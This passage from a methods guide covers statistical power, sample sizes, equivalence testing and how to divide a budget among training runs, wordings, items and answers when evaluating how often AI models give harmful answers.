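The same formula gives the sizes for halving other rates:

| Fall in the rate | One-sided | Two-sided | Harmful answers expected (two-sided) |
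|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 340 | 432 | 43 and 22 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,679 | 4,670 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 37,064 | 47,054 | 47 and 24 |

The last column hardly changes. To detect a halving of the rate of harmful answers, an evaluator needs about 70 harmful answers from the two models together, and collecting them takes more prompts when the harm is rarer.

Public test sets are much smaller than this. In Kaur's simulations, the power to detect the fall from 1% to 0.5% is 18.7% with HarmBench's 400 prompts and 22.6% with AdvBench's 520. The normal formula for a one-sided test gives slightly higher figures, 20.5% and 23.9%. But on HarmBench, one model would give only about four harmful answers and the other about two, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable. An exact one-sided test, which keeps the false-positive rate below 5% even with such small counts, has a power of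 only about 9%.

Giving both models the same prompts could reduce the number needed. In the best case, the safer model complies only with prompts that the other model also complies with. The models then disagree on 0.5% of prompts, and a two-sided test needs about 1,560 prompts. Randomness in the models' answers makes such perfect overlap unlikely. Clustering increases the number needed. With ten prompts per template and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, Kaur's design effect is 1.9, which would raise a requirement of 4,670 prompts to nearly 8,900.

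Showing that a model's rate is below a limit can take far fewer prompts than detecting a difference between two models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the number in AdvBench, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.57%. AdvBench can therefore support a claim that the rate is below 1% on prompts of this kind, but it would usually fail to detect the difference between a model with a 1% rate and one with a 0.5% rate. A test set this small is likely to show that a model is below the limit only if its true rate is well below it. With 520 prompts, the upper bound stays below 1% if the model gives at most one harmful answer. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would meet that standard 90% of the time, but one with a true rate of 0.5% would meet it only 27% of the time.

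### Comparing training methods

When the claim is that one training method is safer than another, the units of analysis are training runs rather than items. If each method has R independent runs whose scores have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference between the methods' mean scores is σ√(2/R). The spread between runs already includes answer noise, so the evaluator doesn't need to add it separately.

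With few runs, the estimate of σ is unreliable, so the test has to use the t distribution with 2R − 2 degrees of freedom. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) uses Welch's version of the t-test, which allows the two methods to have different standard deviations. The table shows the minimum detectable effect with 80% power for a standard deviation of 3.44 points, the value from Chang and colleagues' models. It assumes that every run has its own base model and that σ is the same for both methods.

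| Runs per method | Normal formula (points) | t distribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

With two runs per method, the normal-approximation formula understates the smallest detectable difference by a factor of two. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes 22 runs per method. If the claim concerns only one base model, the relevant standard deviation is the 2.1 points between post-training seeds, and nine runs per method are enough.

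These figures leave out error from the choice of items, which the spread between runs doesn't include. If the items happen to suit one method, every run of that method shares the advantage. Knopov and Shvai point out that adding runs does not reduce this error.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a comparison of two methods can reverse when training is repeated with different seeds. Both methods trained a model on its own answers to mathematics problems. One kept only the answers that matched the known solution, and the other, the majority method, kept the answers on which most of the model's attempts agreed. Xu and colleagues counted how many problems the model could no longer solve for each one it newly could. With the first seed, the majority method looked better, losing 0.55 problems per problem gained compared with 0.70. With two further seeds, it lost 1.53 and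 1.33, compared with 0.74 and 0.45. Pooling the problems from these two seeds gives a p-value of 0.0076, but Xu and colleagues don't rely on it, because so few training runs can't support a general claim about the methods.

Training runs are expensive, so researchers have to choose between training more models and repeating the training of fewer. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to keep this in mind when comparing a paper with single runs of five models to one with five runs of a single model.

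### Power by simulation

The formulas become unreliable when harmful answers are rare, and they become awkward when a design has several crossed factors or unequal clusters. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), which studies tests for whether a model saw the questions during training, found the textbook normal formula inaccurate at the very sample sizes it recommends. An evaluator can instead simulate the planned evaluation many times:

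1. Choose the true difference that the evaluation should detect, and take the variance components from a pilot, for example from the crossed random-effects model that Messing recommends.
2. Draw random effects for every item, wording, judge and training run in the planned design. The two models' effects on the same item should be correlated as they were in the pilot.
3. Convert the effects into a compliance rate for each combination, and draw K yes/no answers from each rate.
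4. Analyse the simulated data exactly as the real data will be analysed, and record whether the difference is significant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results estimates the power.
6. Change the number of items, answers or runs until the power is high enough.

With 1,000 repetitions of the simulation, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Running the simulation with a true difference of zero is a useful check on the planned analysis, since about 5% of the results should then be significant. If 15% are, the analysis is wrong, perhaps because it ignores clusters.

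Two experiments on how language models influence people planned their samples this way. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) fitted a multilevel model to 386 pilot observations and simulated 1,000 datasets for each candidate sample size, using the pilot's estimates of the effects and variances. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) ran a pilot with 35 participants to estimate how accurately people would answer its questions. Its simulations then assumed that persuasion by a language model would raise compliance by 10% and persuasion by a person by 5%. Based on these simulations, the researchers increased the number of questions per participant from five to ten.

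Assuming an effect size is usually safer than estimating it from the pilot, because a small pilot can greatly overstate the effect and make the main study too small. The assumed effect should be the smallest one that would change a decision.

The simulation also has to use the test that the evaluator will apply. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, calculated the power of earlier studies that asked each question five times. The power to detect a large effect for a single model and question was 15% to 19% with a rank-based test and 17% to 23% with a t-test on log counts. Reaching 80% would have taken more than ten repetitions.

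### Missed harms and false alarms

The usual 80% power at the 5% level guards more strictly against false alarms than against missed differences. This makes sense when a false alarm is the more harmful mistake, but in safety work a missed danger can be much worse. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* about harmful-uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a harmful task (or a safe substitute for it) with a model's help than without it. They propose at least 95% power at the 5% level for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They also advise against strict corrections for testing several hypotheses, because these can hide real risks.

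Raising the power from 80% to 95% changes z_β from 0.84 to 1.645 and increases the required sample size by 66%. The two-sided test for a fall from 1% to 0.5% would need 7,732 prompts per model instead of 4,670. If the sample size is fixed, the minimum detectable effect rises instead. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tested whether AI agents that operate a computer leak private information, had 117 cases per group and reports a minimum detectable difference in leakage rates of 11.7 percentage points with 80% power and 14.8 with 95% power.

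An evaluator who can tolerate a 20% false-positive rate can reach 95% power with only 9% more items than the usual design. This design could suit a first screening in which a positive result leads to a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for a published claim that one model is more dangerous than another.

A comparison that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the models are equally safe. Suppose a new model's compliance rate is 0.5 points higher than the old one's, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The difference is not significant, but the new model could easily be 1.5 points worse.

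In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least a margin m. The evaluator chooses m before the evaluation, as the largest difference that would not matter. Two one-sided tests (TOST) then check whether the data rule out a difference above m and a difference below −m. If each test uses the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. In the example, the interval runs from −0.8 to 1.8 points, so the evaluator can conclude that the models are equivalent for a margin of 2 points but not for a margin of 1. If the only concern is that the new model might be worse, the test against the upper margin is enough.

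Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of them stated a margin in advance. Singh calculates the number of items needed for an equivalence test from the share of items on which two models disagree, p_d:

$$N = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

The median disagreement across 1,707 comparisons was 12%. At that rate, an evaluation needs 1,855 items for a margin of 2 points, or 7,722 if the evaluator ignores pairing. With 1,855 items, each one-sided test has 80% power when the models are truly equal, but an equivalence test requires both to succeed. Each fails 20% of the time, in different samples, so the equivalence test has only 60% power, not the 80% Singh describes. Reaching 80% takes about 2,570 items.

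The margin has to suit the base rate. A margin of 2 points is reasonable for a mathematics test, but if a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, a rate of 2.9% would count as equivalent. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.25 points needs about 13,700 items if the models disagree on 1% of requests. Two models with the same average can also differ on individual items. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same task accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

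An equivalence test of two training methods requires many runs. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed a comparison of two methods with two runs each. The outcome was AUROC, which measures how well a model separates two classes and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The methods differed by less than 0.006, but the test could not establish equivalence within 0.01 (p = 0.33). Given the variation between runs, it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. Even if the methods were identical, the test would need 12 runs of each to have 80% power.

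When an evaluation can't establish equivalence, researchers can still report how large a difference remains possible. Xu and colleagues first used only ten prompts to test whether self-training weakened refusals, and refusals appeared to fall by 10 points. With 50 prompts, the drop disappeared. Three repetitions of the larger test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the −11.5-point change was significant. Xu and colleagues concluded that any change was smaller than about 11 points, not that self-training had no effect.

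## Dividing a fixed budget among runs, wordings, items and answers

A power calculation gives the standard error an evaluation needs. The cost of reaching it depends on the design, because a new training run, a new item and another answer to an existing item cost different amounts and reduce different parts of the variance. With variance components from a pilot and rough prices, an evaluator can look for the design that gives the smallest standard error within the budget.

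### New items or more answers per item

Take one model, one wording and one judge. Suppose an item costs c_item to write and check, and each answer costs c_answer, including the judge's label. With K answers per item, a budget B pays for B/(c_item + K c_answer) items. The variance of the score is then

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)\left(c_{\text{item}}+K\,c_{\text{answer}}\right)$$

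where the between-item variance is the variance of the item means and the within-item variance is the answer noise. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}}c_{\text{item}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}c_{\text{answer}}+K\sigma^2_{\text{between}}c_{\text{answer}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}c_{\text{item}}}{K}$$

Only the last two terms depend on K. One grows with K, because repeated answers use up money that could have bought new items. The other shrinks, because each item yields more information for its fixed price. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of answers per item:

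$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{answer}}}\times\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}}$$

If adding an item uses no budget beyond its answers, the shrinking term disappears and the variance rises with every repeated answer, so K = 1 is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this result for a fixed total number of answers, assuming that more independent prompts are freely available.

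An item and an answer rarely cost the same. Suppose an expert who earns $60 an hour needs ten minutes to write and check a request, and an answer with its label costs 2 cents. An item then costs $10, as much as 500 answers. In the Beta case from the section on repeated answers, the within-item variance was five times the between-item variance, so K*, the best number of answers per item, is √(500 × 5), or 50. If 25 evaluations will use the same items, the cost per item is 40 cents for each evaluation, and K* falls to 10. For an agent task where one attempt costs $5, K* is about 3, even if only one evaluation uses the item.

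The variance changes little near the optimum. When the optimal number of answers per item, K*, is 10, taking 5 or 20 instead raises the variance by only 11% and the standard error by about 5%. Taking a single answer would nearly triple the variance. A rough estimate of the prices is therefore good enough, as long as it isn't off by a factor of a hundred.

Researchers who randomize whole schools or clinics face the same trade-off between more groups and more people per group. *Optimal allocation of subjects in a cluster randomized trial* (2018) cites solutions for equal-sized groups dating back to Raudenbush (1997). The ratio of within-group to between-group variance is (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. If ρ = 0.3 and a new scenario costs as much as ten paraphrases, the best number of paraphrases per scenario is √(10 × 0.7/0.3), or about five. At those prices, the 20 paraphrases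 per scenario in the earlier example would have been a poor use of money.

In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) tested this kind of advice by running three designs that each used about 34 million tokens. They compared two ways for a model to search a collection of web pages before answering a question. An evaluator can add questions, repeat the search for a question, or draw several answers from the same search results. The score is F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

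| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with more questions was more efficient in tokens, as the formula suggests when questions come from an existing collection. But the dollar cost also depends on search requests, of which the design with 446 questions needed 5,435 and the one with 174 needed 2,128, and on the provider's discount for text it has recently processed. Ning and colleagues could not tell which of these two designs was more efficient in dollars, whatever the price of a search. An evaluator should compare designs in whichever unit is scarce, such as tokens or dollars.

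Estimates of the inputs to such a calculation can be unreliable. In a separate test on 48 questions with two searches each, differences between questions seemed to account for 69.5% of the variance of a single result and differences between searches for 16.5%. With five searches for each of the same questions, the shares were 31.6% and 55.0%. Forecasts of the standard error were much more reliable. For the three designs in the table, a forecast from the variance components of an earlier 96-question pilot came within 4.0% of the measured values. A simpler forecast, which scaled the pilot's standard error by the inverse square root of the number of questions, came within 3.5%.

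A claim about a fixed set of tasks needs some repeated answers even when K = 1 would give the best estimate. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, estimate the average score over 4,400 planned attempts, five at each of 880 programming tasks. If the five attempts at each task always agree, one attempt per task gives the exact score. But the evaluator can't know that they agree, so a valid interval has to allow for disagreement. Cheng and colleagues therefore use 1,100 attempts, running every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, and set the width of the interval from the number of disagreements. The evaluator has to choose the 220 tasks before seeing any results. Compared with 1,100 attempts drawn at random from the 4,400, this design gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

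### Two ways to spend 6,000 answers

Most budgets have to cover wordings and training runs as well. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often models trained by a certain method show some harmful behaviour, and the rate was about 10% in a pilot. The evaluator has 300 items and can collect 6,000 answers, or 20 per item. All 20 could come from one model in one wording, or the evaluator could train five models, write four wordings, and collect one answer to each item from each model in each wording.

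The table gives each source's variance component, in squared percentage points, and how much of it remains after averaging. The components add up to 900, the variance of a yes/no score with a mean of 10%. The example sets all other interactions to zero and treats the judge as fixed.

| Source | Component | One run, one wording, K = 20 | Five runs, four wordings, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 9 | 9.00 | 1.80 |
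| Wording | 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Item | 150 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Item × wording | 100 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Residual | 637 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Total variance | 900 | 13.94 | 3.49 |
| Standard error (points) | | 3.73 | 1.87 |

The second design halves the standard error with the same number of answers. The residual makes up 71% of the variance of a single answer but adds little to the variance of the average, because both designs divide it by 6,000. Runs and wordings make up less than 2% of the variance of a single answer, but they account for 93% of the variance of the average when there is only one run and one wording.

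Treating the single run's 6,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(900/6,000), or 0.39 points. Clustering by item gives √((150 + 100 + 637/20)/300), or 0.97 points. The clustered figure is correct for a claim about this one model in this one wording, on items like these. For a claim about the training method, the true standard error is almost four times the clustered figure, and the evaluator cannot estimate the difference from one run in one wording.

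When every answer uses the same amount of the budget, asking an item in a new wording is always at least as good as repeating an old one. Both reduce the residual by the same amount, but the new wording also reduces the two wording terms. K = 1 is therefore a sensible default once there are several wordings. An exception is an evaluation designed to measure the effect of wording itself, since Feng and colleagues need at least two calls per combination to remove the noise from that estimate.

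The five-run design still takes more answers than it needs. The evaluator could show each item to each run in only one of the four wordings, with a quarter of the items in each wording, and change the assignment from run to run. This takes 1,500 answers instead of 6,000, and the standard error rises only from 1.87 to 1.95 points. The evaluator could use the savings for more training runs, since the number of runs limits precision here.

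### The price of a training run

The formula for K* also works one level up, with runs in place of items. Suppose that a training run costs as much as 2,000 answers. Counting only the run and residual variance, the best number of answers per run is

$$\sqrt{2{,}000\times\frac{637}{9}}\approx 376$$

The calculation can leave out items and wordings because their terms depend on how many different ones the whole evaluation uses, not on how many answers each run gives. The five-run design uses 1,200 answers per run, over three times the optimum. Including training, it needs a budget equivalent to 16,000 answers. Seven runs that each answer the 300 items once, with wordings in rotation, need about the same budget (16,100) and give a standard error of 1.78 points.

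That gain is small because the optimum is flat here too. Using too few runs is much worse than using slightly too many answers. The stage of training that the evaluator repeats also matters. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak data, for example, a second base model improved precision more than three extra post-training seeds did.

The plan depends heavily on the run component, which is also the one that a pilot estimates worst. If the value of 9 came from five runs, the cautious planning value from the section on pilots would be 2.4 times as large, or about 22. The next table varies the run component and holds the others fixed. All three designs use 300 items and 6,000 answers.

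| Standard error (points) | Run component 1 | Run component 9 | Run component 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, one wording, K = 20 | 2.44 | 3.73 | 5.19 |
| One run, 20 wordings, K = 1 | 1.35 | 3.13 | 4.78 |
| Five runs, four wordings, K = 1 | 1.37 | 1.87 | 2.47 |
| Best number of answers per run | 1,129 | 376 | 241 |

If training runs differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single run with 20 wordings is as precise as five runs with four wordings and costs half as much. With a run component of 9 or 22, extra wordings can't make up for having fewer runs. A developer who only wants to know about one model can drop the run term. The standard error is then 2.22 points for the design with one wording and 0.91 points for the design with 20.

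The precision of a single rate is also not the same as the ability to compare two methods. Suppose each method gets five runs, and all ten models answer the same 300 items in the same four wordings. This takes 12,000 answers. If items and wordings affect both methods equally, their terms cancel, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{9}{5}+\frac{637}{6{,}000}\right)}=1.95\text{ points}$$

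Multiplying by 2.80 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 5.5 points. With only ten runs, the test should use the t distribution, which raises the minimum to about 6.2 points. A method that cut the rate from 10% to 5% would be a major improvement, but this evaluation would miss it about 40% of the time. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 18 runs per method.

The assumption that wordings affect both methods equally may be wrong. If the difference between the methods varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, using four wordings adds 2²/4 = 1 to the variance of the estimated difference and raises its standard error to 2.19 points.

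Models being compared should answer the same items, although an average is most precise with as many distinct items as possible. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves both statements for a simple additive model of scores. It also warns about comparing models that have answered different numbers of items. If the items get steadily harder, the model that has answered more of them looks worse than it is. An evaluator who might run out of money partway through should therefore shuffle the items beforehand.

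### What wordings and judges cost in two benchmarks

The plan above used assumed prices and variance components. Messing used real data on AILuminate, the safety benchmark described in the section on wording and judges, to project the standard error of 360 possible designs, and compared each with the number of calls to judge models the design required. In the starting design, one judge labelled each of 141 items once, using one version of the instructions.

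| Design with 141 items | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one judge | 1 | Baseline |
| Three wordings, three judges | 9 times | 49% lower |
| Five wordings, three judges, eight repeats | 120 times | A further 5% lower |

Repeats helped little in the last design because the noise they average out was already negligible. Beyond about 1,000 calls, extra calls of any kind made little difference. For evaluators who can't exceed the baseline budget, using fewer items and more judges lowers the standard error by 9%, which is hardly worth a redesign.

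These savings, and the finding that adding judges was the best single change, depend on counting differences in strictness between judges as error. With the judges fixed, as an earlier section explained, doubling the items was better. The wordings here are again versions of the judge's instructions, not of the harmful requests.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Messing could check the projected plan against the true accuracy on the available questions. Based on a 30-item pilot, the plan was to spend first on the 170 remaining items and only then on new wordings. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the plan's at every budget. Asking each question once did as well as the plan until the items ran out. After that, its error stopped falling, while the plan kept averaging over wordings and ended with about half the error.

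The test ran out of items because its pool had only 200 questions. The full MMLU has thousands, so the result is most relevant to evaluators whose question set is small and hard to extend, as is common in dangerous-capability evaluations. In Messing's simulations, the projection identified the best single change every time, but the default simulations generated data that matched the projection's assumptions.

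### Why studies disagree about items and ratings

Human raters cost more than judge models, so researchers have argued for years about whether to collect one rating for each of many items or many ratings for each of a few. Recent studies give opposite advice, mostly because they measure different things.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends a single rating per item. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, with three translators for each document. The researchers simulated smaller studies from these ratings and calculated how often a repeat study would put every significantly different pair of systems in the same order. For a fixed number of ratings, rankings were more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many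 documents were each rated twice.

Riley and colleagues also recommend having the same translator rate all systems' translations of a document, so that a harsh rater doesn't penalize one system more than another. They expect their advice on the number of ratings to change for tasks where raters differ more than items do.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that as many as 100 responses per item can be worthwhile. They simulated human ratings, based on data sets of toxic and offensive comments, and two models. One model reproduced the distribution of human ratings and the other deviated slightly from it. With the total number of responses fixed, some ways of scoring the models detected this difference more reliably with fewer items and more responses per item.

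The explanation lies in the scores Homan and colleagues used, which included the mean absolute error, the distance between a model's average rating of an item and the average human rating, averaged over items. Suppose 30% of people consider a certain comment toxic. One model calls it toxic 30% of the time and another 40% of the time, so their true errors are 0 and 10 points. With one human rating and one model rating per item, the first model disagrees with the human 42% of the time and the second 46% of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 4. Adding items would make the estimate of this smaller gap more precise, but only adding ratings per item can restore the full gap.

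An average compliance rate doesn't have this problem, because noise in single answers is as likely to push it up as down. The same study found that adding items can help more than adding responses even when the score is based on human ratings. This happened when the score only counted the items on which one model came closer to the human average, because small changes in an item's average rarely change which model is closer.

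Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend adding items to check whether a model agrees with the majority of people, and adding raters per item to check whether it captures the range of opinion. They consider the usual one to five raters per item often too few, and advise more than ten for capturing the range of opinion. In their simulations, a total of around 1,000 ratings was enough with the right balance of items and raters.

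Those simulations treated every rating as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the simulations while tracking who gave each rating. They used DICES, in which 123 people each rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and a set of comments rated for toxicity in batches of 20. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings tested that produced a significant difference between the simulated models, and the best number of ratings per item at that total.

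| Data and score | Raters not tracked | Raters tracked |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 (40 per item) | 1,000 (100 per item) |
| DICES, agreement with the majority | 5,000 (40 per item) | 5,000 (40 per item) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 (9 per item) | 1,000 (20 per item) |
| Toxicity, agreement with the majority | 500 (1 per item) | 2,500 (1 per item) |

Accounting for which rater gave each rating raised the p-values and, for the toxicity data, multiplied the number of ratings needed by two to five. A rater's habits affect every item they rate, just as a training run affects every answer, so treating the ratings as independent overstates how much information they provide.

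The table also shows that Korn and Welty's rule is too simple. For agreement with the majority, the best number of ratings per item was 1 in one data set and 40 in the other. Part of that difference may arise because the toxicity set has only five raters per comment, so a simulation with 20 has to reuse them. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results resembled those for the toxicity set. None of these simulations compared two real models, so the exact numbers are a weak guide for a new evaluation.

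For planning, choosing the estimand resolves most of the disagreement. An evaluator who wants an average rate should add items until they become expensive, then follow the formula for K*. More responses per item are worthwhile when the estimand depends on each item's own distribution, such as the share of requests that would yield a harmful answer within ten attempts, or how divided people are about whether an answer is unsafe. Larsen's advice to take three or more answers per request also falls into this second category, because it concerns classifying single requests.

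### What to write down before the first run

A plan protects an evaluation only if the evaluator fixes it before seeing results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* registered its analysis in advance, a practice it calls "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and reports that the choice of scoring method alone could create or reverse its findings. Messing calculates how much a developer could gain from selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by people's votes. If one judge with one set of instructions replaced the voters, a developer who submitted 27 equally good variants of a model and published only the highest-scoring one could expect to gain 56 rating points from noise. Averaging over five wordings of the instructions and three judges would cut this gain to 32 points.

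In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and sorted their recommendations into five stages. Two of these come before any results. The design stage covers goals, validity and preregistration (publicly recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data). The stage before execution covers the protocol, the scoring and its validation, and pilots and baselines.

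Reuel and colleagues' online tool, which collects published results for 5,816 models, records little of this. It includes only what evaluators usually publish and leaves pilots and advance commitments to preregistration systems. Published results often omit even basic settings. They found that at least one setting needed to reproduce the score was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the collection.

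For the comparison of two training methods above, a short plan could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The difference in the rate of the behaviour between models trained by the two methods, for requests and wordings like those sampled, as labelled by one named judge |
| Unit of replication | The training run, each with its own base model |
| Pilot values | Run 9, wording 4, item 150, item × wording 100, residual 637, with the number of runs, wordings and items behind them |
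| Smallest difference of interest | 5 points |
| Design | Seven runs per method, 300 shared items, four shared wordings, one answer each |
| Stopping rule | No comparison of the methods until all 14 runs are complete |
| Analysis | Welch's t-test on the 14 run averages, two-sided, at the 5% level |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) defines the smallest difference of interest as the threshold below which an effect is too small to matter. Setting it at 5 points changed the design from five runs per method to seven, because five runs can reliably detect only differences of 6.2 points or more. If seven runs exceed the budget, it is better to find out before training.

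Readers need to know the unit of replication to know the sample size. Without it, someone could analyse the 16,800 answers as if they were independent and declare a tiny difference significant. Readers also need to know how many levels each pilot value is based on, because a run variance component estimated from three runs is close to a guess.

Evaluators need a stopping rule because testing the data repeatedly produces more false positives. An evaluator who tests for a difference after each fifth of the data, and stops as soon as one is significant, will declare a difference between equally safe models about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Stopping when the estimate is precise enough is safer, because the decision doesn't depend on which model is ahead.

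Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item or a whole task once a Bayesian interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chooses in advance, such as 5 percentage points. If the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool by default multiplies the interval's width by five before the comparison, so in this example the interval has to be narrower than 1 point. Without this adjustment, a short series of harmless answers could end the test before a rare harm appeared.

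In nine trials with about 200 items and ten answers per item, the tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the answers. The shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most. The savings look large partly because ten answers per item is a high baseline. The lowest rate in these trials was about 5%, so they didn't test the rule for rare harms, which Pilditch examined separately. The tool also can't determine when an evaluation has enough training runs or judges, because its interval accounts only for variation across items and repeated answers.

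The analysis entry should also settle in advance questions that are easy to argue about later, such as whether to count a failed training run, like the bad one in the Greek reasoning study, and how to score an answer that the judge can't label. Evaluators can still depart from the plan if they report every deviation, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* did. For tests whose details could help someone cause harm, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep the plans in access-controlled archives and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins.
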